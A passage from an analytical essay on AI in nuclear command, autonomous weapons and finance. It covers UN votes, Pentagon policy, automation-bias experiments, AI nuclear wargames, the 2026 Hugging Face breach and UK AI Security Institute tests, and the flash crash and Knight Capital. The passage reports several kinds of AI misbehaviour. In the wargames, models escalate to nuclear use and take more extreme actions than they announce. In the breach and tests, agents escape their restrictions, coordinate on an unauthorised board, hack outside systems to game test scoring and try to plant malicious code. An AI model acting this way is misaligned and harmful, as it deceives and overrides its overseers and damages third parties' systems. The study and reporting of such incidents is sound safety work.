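The opponents criticized the text's content and timing, but did not argue for letting AI launch missiles. Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked risks outside command systems, and differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

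Some countries that voted in favour had doubts. Switzerland said part of the wording might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. That objection is fair as long as people check the software's output.

Three of the opponents had already promised human control, so their votes are poor evidence that they plan to abandon it. The votes do suggest that the three will resist outside rules about how to keep that promise. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour, even in a non-binding text.

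In 2024 the United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in general, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 and led to a three-day discussion in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

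The nuclear resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for its 2026 session. That October, the disarmament committee voted on other nuclear texts, including a Japanese resolution calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). As of early December, there is no confirmed result of a second vote on nuclear AI.

### America's rules for autonomous weapons

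The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

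Arms Control Today notes that the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's rule has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles needs less supervision than a drone that hunts for people in a town. But the vague wording also lets the Pentagon automate much more without breaking the rule.

The Pentagon requested about $55 billion for the 2027 financial year for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. That is more than 240 times the $225 million the group had the year before. At a hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief.

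Congress may not appropriate the money requested, and some of it would presumably buy uncrewed weapons that are not autonomous, such as drones that people fly by remote control. The request is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to be able to do than of how much authority it has given to software.

Emil Michael, the defence under secretary responsible for research, told Ernst that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing enemy capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran. He gave the example of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence that would include interceptors in space. He hoped one of these interceptors could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

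Ninety seconds leaves people little time to confer. An autonomous missile defense system with such a short deadline could cause an incident that puts nuclear forces on alert, even though its targets are machines. For example, if an interceptor destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, China might see this as the start of a war.

The Senate committee's draft is meant to make human judgement more concrete. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The same draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gives a large role in testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

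### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle.

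The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Michael told the senators that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons. He also complained that the company had asked whether the military misused its software in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. He said that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so those terms could not be unreasonable.

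Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the hearing that all the armed services were using Anthropic's models and were supposed to stop within two months. But the White House had reportedly overruled the Pentagon in the case of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency. According to The Cipher Brief, the agency's revised contract dropped the phrase "any lawful use" and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on data about American citizens.

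The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country defends itself. But "all lawful uses" is a loose limit when the law does not define how much human judgement a weapon needs. The dispute also supports the argument that competition pushes people to hand control to AI, since a company that refuses can lose the work to competitors that agree.

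### Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps drones reach targets that people have chosen. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a drone just before it hits. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone for the last stretch without needing a signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

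An army needs between five and ten drones on average for each hit at a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, but fewer than two at 70 to 80 per cent. Whatever diplomats decide, a commander with a limited supply of drones has an obvious reason to use the software.

A person still selects the target for these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Having the software select the target would be a small technical step, because software that can track a tank after a pilot has marked it already has much of what it needs to find one by itself. Africanews reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, armed forces have used drones that strike independently in a few cases but have not introduced them widely.

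In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI earlier in the targeting process. Agahi writes that AI analysed intelligence and identified possible targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

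The public evidence does not establish how much AI contributed to that mistake, and outdated or incorrect intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI. But faster targeting makes such errors harder to catch. If analysts produce ten times as many targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers have a tenth as much time to check each one.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

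The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers in the 1990s. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider autonomous weapons. They had discussed the subject for years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude a legally binding agreement by the end of that year.

Countries at the UN talks agreed to work towards rules by 2028. About 100 states supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. Earlier in the week, several formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected over procedure. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the final text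 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a "concrete result". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Her description seems more accurate, because the states with the most advanced weapons accepted no new limits. Negotiations could still help states work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate. But by 2028 many more armies may depend on weapons that a treaty would restrict.

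### Whether a human in the loop is a real check

Nearly all these policies rely on a person who can reject what a machine proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, either by following its bad advice or by overlooking problems the system misses.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment. They asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

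Experts make the same mistake as the students, who had little at stake in a simulation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong.

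In an experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), volunteers looked at aerial images, identified people as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed with them, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy dropped from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

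People can trust machines too little as well as too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that training could help, although brief training might increase overtrust.

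No published experiment could reproduce a nuclear crisis, and warning officers train much more than these volunteers did. The results are most useful as a reason not to assume that an extra person makes a system safe. If two officers each have a 65 per cent chance of accepting a false warning and judge it independently, the chance that both accept it is about 42 per cent. If both read the same convincing AI summary, that chance could be close to 65 per cent, and the second officer would add very little protection.

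Trusting the machine can also be sensible most of the time. Suppose an AI system is right in 99 per cent of cases and an officer working alone is right in 90 per cent. An officer who always agrees with the system will make a tenth as many mistakes as one who ignores it, but will catch none of the system's errors, even though catching them is the officer's job. This may be acceptable for routine work, but not when a single error could start a nuclear war.

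In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile. Soldiers made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and no good way to tell that the computer was wrong.

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

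If the officers' account is right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. An army that wants thousands of targets quickly therefore has to hire many more reviewers or accept superficial reviews.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly argues that human control of nuclear weapons loses much of its meaning if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that people need AI to keep up. The president would keep the legal authority but have less chance to use it well.

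AI could give leaders more time to decide by sorting evidence in one minute that would take analysts five. Whether leaders could use the four minutes saved would depend on how commanders and rivals adapted, and the gain might disappear if a rival also used AI to attack faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants governments to include AI in fail-safe reviews, which are regular independent examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident or without authority. Such reviews could use exercises to test whether officers reject false AI warnings, which would be more informative than a policy stating that they can.

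### What secrecy leaves unknown

Governments publish very little about nuclear command. Outsiders do not know which AI models, if any, help prepare the assessments that reach a president, or how often officers disagree with them. They know even less about China, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea than about the United States, where congressional hearings and budget requests reveal some of the government's plans, so the United States may appear further ahead in automating its weapons than it is.

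Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. The Senate committee's proposed record of near misses would help the Pentagon, but other countries would learn from it only if the Pentagon shared it. If an AI error nearly caused a war, the public might not hear of it until many years later, as with the false alarm of 1983, or might never hear of it.

It is hard to tell how much control software has over conventional weapons. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone while doing so. A drone's wreckage may look the same whether a person or software picked the target, and an army can switch between the two with a software update.

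## How AI systems have behaved in simulated wars and real networks

Outsiders cannot watch AI systems advise a government in a real crisis, so researchers have put the systems in charge of invented countries in simulations. These simulations are the main public evidence on how AI models act when given power over weapons. Evidence on whether AI systems take access without permission comes mostly from accidents. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that were supposed to be taking tests attacked the computers of outside organisations.

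### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known recent war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

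On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time. The 30 actions formed an escalation ladder that ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protests, conventional war and battlefield nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions of the actions.

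Each model made 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts as two. The table shows the percentage of those appearances in which a model reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Battlefield nuclear use (450) | Threat to bomb cities (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
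| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did about 7 per cent of the time. After one side took an action at the nuclear levels, which begin with signalling, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

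All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games, but only Gemini chose it. Payne had included accidents in the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme, and the opponent would not know that this was a mistake. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and battlefield strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

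*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for writing in places as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to go that far. It adds that both games then ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not respond to the mistake. The criticism is fair, but the accidents still show a danger in making nuclear threats. If a model takes nuclear actions for ten turns with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each time, the chance of at least one accident is about 65 per cent. Threatening nuclear war without meaning to start one can therefore fail even if the model never chooses to go further than it planned. This supports the view that handing over control to an AI is dangerous even if the AI does not seek power.

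### Two meanings of "95 per cent"

Headlines about the study used the figure of 95 per cent for different things. King's College London used it for signalling, which means announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration or moving them forward, in its press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Tom's Hardware used it for detonations in *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*.

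Payne reports that both players used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one player did so in every game. Payne also reports battlefield nuclear use in 20 out of 21 games, or 95 per cent. Neither 95 per cent figure refers to all-out nuclear war, which was rare.

The figure for battlefield use may be slightly too high. Payne appears to count every game in which a player reached at least 450 on the ladder. That would include games in which a player threatened to bomb cities, which ranks at 850, but never fired anything. He mentions three occasions on which such a threat came before any nuclear strike. If those were in three separate games that never went on to a strike, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

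Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave lower figures, with battlefield use in about 75 per cent of games and threats of strategic strikes in about half. Those figures are close to the rates per player, since 32 of the 42 appearances reached 450 (battlefield use) and 18 reached 850 (strategic threats). The rates per game are higher because a game counts if either player reaches the level. The article also reported that no model chose all-out war voluntarily, but Gemini did.

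### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither player had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. Half of these games ended well before the deadline because one player had gained a decisive lead.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them. The median of its highest actions rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to bomb cities and a final warning). Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini predicted a purely conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear strikes.

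Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution comes from a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He suggests that this training made nuclear escalation less likely without ruling it out, but accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause. Whatever the cause, a safety test without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of how GPT-5.2 behaves under one, and real nuclear crises have very short deadlines.

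But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the model read that its opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the country's independence, and the model read in its instructions that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline could separate them.

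The rules also rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing Payne's game well. The player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both players chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could destroy its opponent's cities and win. A real leader who did this would have to expect retaliation.

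### Practised deception

The models' actions often differed from what they had announced. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but when it took actions between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

This resembles the patient system that Carlsmith and others worry about, which behaves well until it has something to gain by doing otherwise. The results are good evidence that these models could build up trust and exploit it. They are weak evidence that the models would do this to the people who run them, because players in Payne's game made a public announcement and chose an action privately, and bluffing is a normal part of such games.

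It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 planned its surprise attacks. Payne allows that its reputation for restraint and its sudden escalation may have been separate effects of how it responds to deadlines. An opponent would have been equally surprised either way.

### Earlier games, and how people play

A study before Payne's also found that language models escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models from 2023 run eight invented countries. Several tended to escalate, sometimes without an obvious trigger, and the most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. This suggests that the training helps, although Payne's results with GPT-5.2 suggest that its effect can depend on the situation.

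In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same task. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but this depended on which model the researchers used and how they asked. Choices changed, for example, if a model had to write out a discussion among the players before deciding. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, so a team of cautious diplomats would have made much the same choices as a team of bold officers.

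The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did. Payne's study had no human players, and he compares his results with history instead. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but leaders have rarely faced situations as extreme as the ones he invented.

In other wargames, people have sometimes avoided using nuclear weapons and sometimes escalated to nuclear war. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War games and found that senior players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon exercise in 1983, escalated to a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. To find out whether AI models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, researchers would have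 to have both play the same game.

### What a wargame can show

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between AI models provide data about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They study nuclear escalation with wargames, in which the players' discussions often matter more than the result. This is a strong objection to using Payne's games to predict a war between human leaders, but it matters less here because the question is how the models themselves would behave.

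Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for why the models might escalate, which they call plausible but do not claim to have proved. The books and articles from which models learn contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since a threat works only if others believe it. They discuss their doubts in private, so a model would learn the exaggeration but not the doubts. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, is less sure of the cause. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

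Role-play is another reason to be cautious about these results. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and fond of risk, so some of the erratic behaviour may have come from following that description. He replies that the models swapped roles between games and kept their own styles. A model may also treat a simulated crisis as a story, in which case its choices may not show what it would do in a real one. But a model that advised a real government would also receive its role and the facts of the crisis as text. It might not be able to tell that the crisis was real, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be more careful if it could.

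Small changes in wording can also affect a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made different decisions after researchers reworded a crisis or simply ran it again. The benchmark therefore runs each question repeatedly, shuffles the order of the answers and adds sentences that frame the same situation differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained. If a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons depends on such details, no single percentage describes that willingness, and the dependence would be a reason not to rely on the model in a crisis.

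Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly. Running more would not be expensive. The anonymous newsletter skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, estimates from published prices that the models' output for the 21 games cost less than $30. At that rate, a thousand games would cost about $1,400. Newer models have replaced the three he tested, so the results may no longer describe the models people use.

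Other researchers have tried to make the scenarios more realistic. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, ran simulations of a war over Taiwan with a language model that used data from an exercise with human players. It concluded that using nuclear weapons in the region would not automatically lead to all-out war. This fits Payne's finding that models use battlefield nuclear weapons much more readily than they escalate to total war. But the model learned from a single exercise, so its results cannot independently test what those players believed. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also argues that detailed scenarios are better and that Payne's abstract ones offer limited insight into real escalation.

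Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about the models that armed forces already use to advise human strategists. A model that treats a battlefield nuclear strike as a normal option could influence an officer who trusts its advice, even without seeking power or deceiving anyone. The wargames give more support to the second position, that delegation is dangerous in itself, than to fears of a takeover. Payne told his models to lead a country in a crisis, and he did not test whether they would take control from anyone or refuse to give it back.

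### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence about AI seizing control, because the agents acted without permission and on real computers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also entered other outside systems.

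They were trying to do well in a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The research organisation METR, which investigated at OpenAI's request, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it worked out what it could do.

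METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's joint analysis with Redwood Research, another independent group, is 91 pages long but covers only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

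Karnofsky assumed in his essay that AI systems would act together, and this incident is important evidence on whether they would. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without instructions from people. But they were all trying to pass the same kind of test, so they had a shared interest in cooperating, and about 500 others did not take part. The incident is much weaker evidence on whether systems from rival companies, with different goals, would cooperate against people.

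OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the break-in, and Axios reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face cut off some of the access before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

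The known harm was to computer systems, and people could repair it. The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers because this helped with their task, not because they had been told to attack the company. This is what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. It is therefore stronger evidence for the first position than the game of hide and seek, in which nobody had tried to stop the agents from grabbing things.

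Still, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, a far more limited aim than permanently disempowering humanity. The incident does not close the gap that Thorstad found between wanting something useful and seeking power at any cost. People who doubt the existential risk can also point out that cancelling credentials, a routine measure, worked against hundreds of agents at once. It worked partly because the agents needed those credentials and Hugging Face was paying attention.

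### The UK government's tests

Later that month, something similar happened to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents that were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge had been targeting real people and organisations on the internet.

The AI Security Institute ran its cyber tests 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*.

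According to a passage Willison quoted from the institute's technical paper, the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the passage dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. Although an hour is a quick response to a slow intrusion, it would be too slow to help with a false missile warning.

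The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking, and neither company sells its model in that form. The agents did not have to break out of anything, so this was less of an escape than the Hugging Face incident. An agent whose task is to hack something could also mistake a real website for part of the exercise.

The tests are still useful because they measure how often agents take unauthorised action, which a single incident cannot show. Agents did so in about 8 per cent of the runs. If an organisation ran such an agent 20 times under the same conditions, with the same risk each time, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 82 per cent. The rate should be lower for products with their safeguards on, but companies run those products millions of times.

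### How far this is from a missile or a payment system

Hugging Face lets strangers exchange files over the internet, whereas armed forces keep the networks that carry nuclear orders separate from the internet and reserve them for a small number of known users. An agent that entered one of these networks would still have to produce an order that the crews accepted as genuine, and nothing the agents did in July came close to this.

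Separating a network from the internet does not fully protect it, because people carry devices in and out. In 2008 malicious software from a flash drive spread through classified American military networks, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. The software could collect files but could not command weapons. OpenAI had also tried to separate its agents from the internet, but inside a research system where many programs shared the same equipment. Armed forces should look for such shared equipment in their own networks, particularly if they connect AI agents to them.

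An agent might reach more systems by changing software that other organisations later install, so the attempt on the open-source project was more worrying than an attack on a single website. Banks and armed forces use open-source software, though they usually inspect it first. This project did not accept the malicious code, but an agent that failed there could try many others.

A drone that relies on radio orders from a distant owner is a more accessible target than a nuclear missile. Taking over a few drones could cause a dangerous incident during a crisis. Keeping control of an army while its own engineers tried to take it back would be much harder, and the July agents did not face such opponents for long.

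For payments, the closest comparison is a theft by people. In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its credentials to order 35 payments, worth $951 million, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders looked genuine because they came through the proper channel. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million. A bank then stopped one of these, for $20 million, because the thieves had misspelt "foundation".

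The New York Fed held back the other 30 partly by luck. The address of a bank branch in the orders included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under sanctions, so staff looked more closely. An AI agent would be less likely to make the spelling mistake and might choose a different branch. Even so, the thieves had reached only one customer's account, and the system that settles everyone's payments carried on as normal.

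## How much damage an AI could do through the financial system

Like the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, most financial crimes and accidents do little harm beyond the institutions involved, but a few spread.

An AI system could do harm through finance in four main ways. It could set off a sudden market failure. It could steal or block payments. It could quietly accumulate wealth and use it to influence companies and governments. It could also cause harm without any single mistake, if banks and investors came to depend on it to decide which businesses get money.

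Some of these harms would be much harder to undo than others. Nobody can take back ten years of investment in the wrong factories, while an exchange can cancel a bad trade the same evening. The evidence is best for market failures, because American regulators investigated two of them in detail. Both involved simple trading software, not modern AI, but it still acted faster than people could work out what it was doing.

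### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices fell for much of 6 May 2010 as investors worried about Greek debt. E-Mini futures are contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2.30 p.m. the value of orders waiting to buy them had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

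The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate futures and shares. It reports that the company's software was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

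High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the mutual fund's software responded by selling faster. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000 a minute, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared.

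In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

The futures exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, even though the mutual fund's software kept selling for several more minutes.

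Some shares fell much further. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check the data. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market when sellers needed them. The only quotes left for some orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2.40 p.m. level. The main share indices ended the day about 3 per cent down.

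Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that the crash had no single culprit. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. This is worrying because it suggests that programs doing roughly what their owners intended can wreck a market that is short of buyers, much as Scharre fears that weapons that work as instructed could start a war.

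Prices could recover quickly because the companies whose shares fell were worth about as much at 2.45 p.m. as at 2.30 p.m., so investors had good reason to buy once they had a moment to look. A five-second pause would have helped much less if the companies had been in trouble.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In July 2012 it updated the software that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

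Power Peg split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked this total to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending small orders to the exchanges long after it had bought or sold enough.

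Knight's server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The mistake cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced, and they eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

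Knight also had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the problem while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

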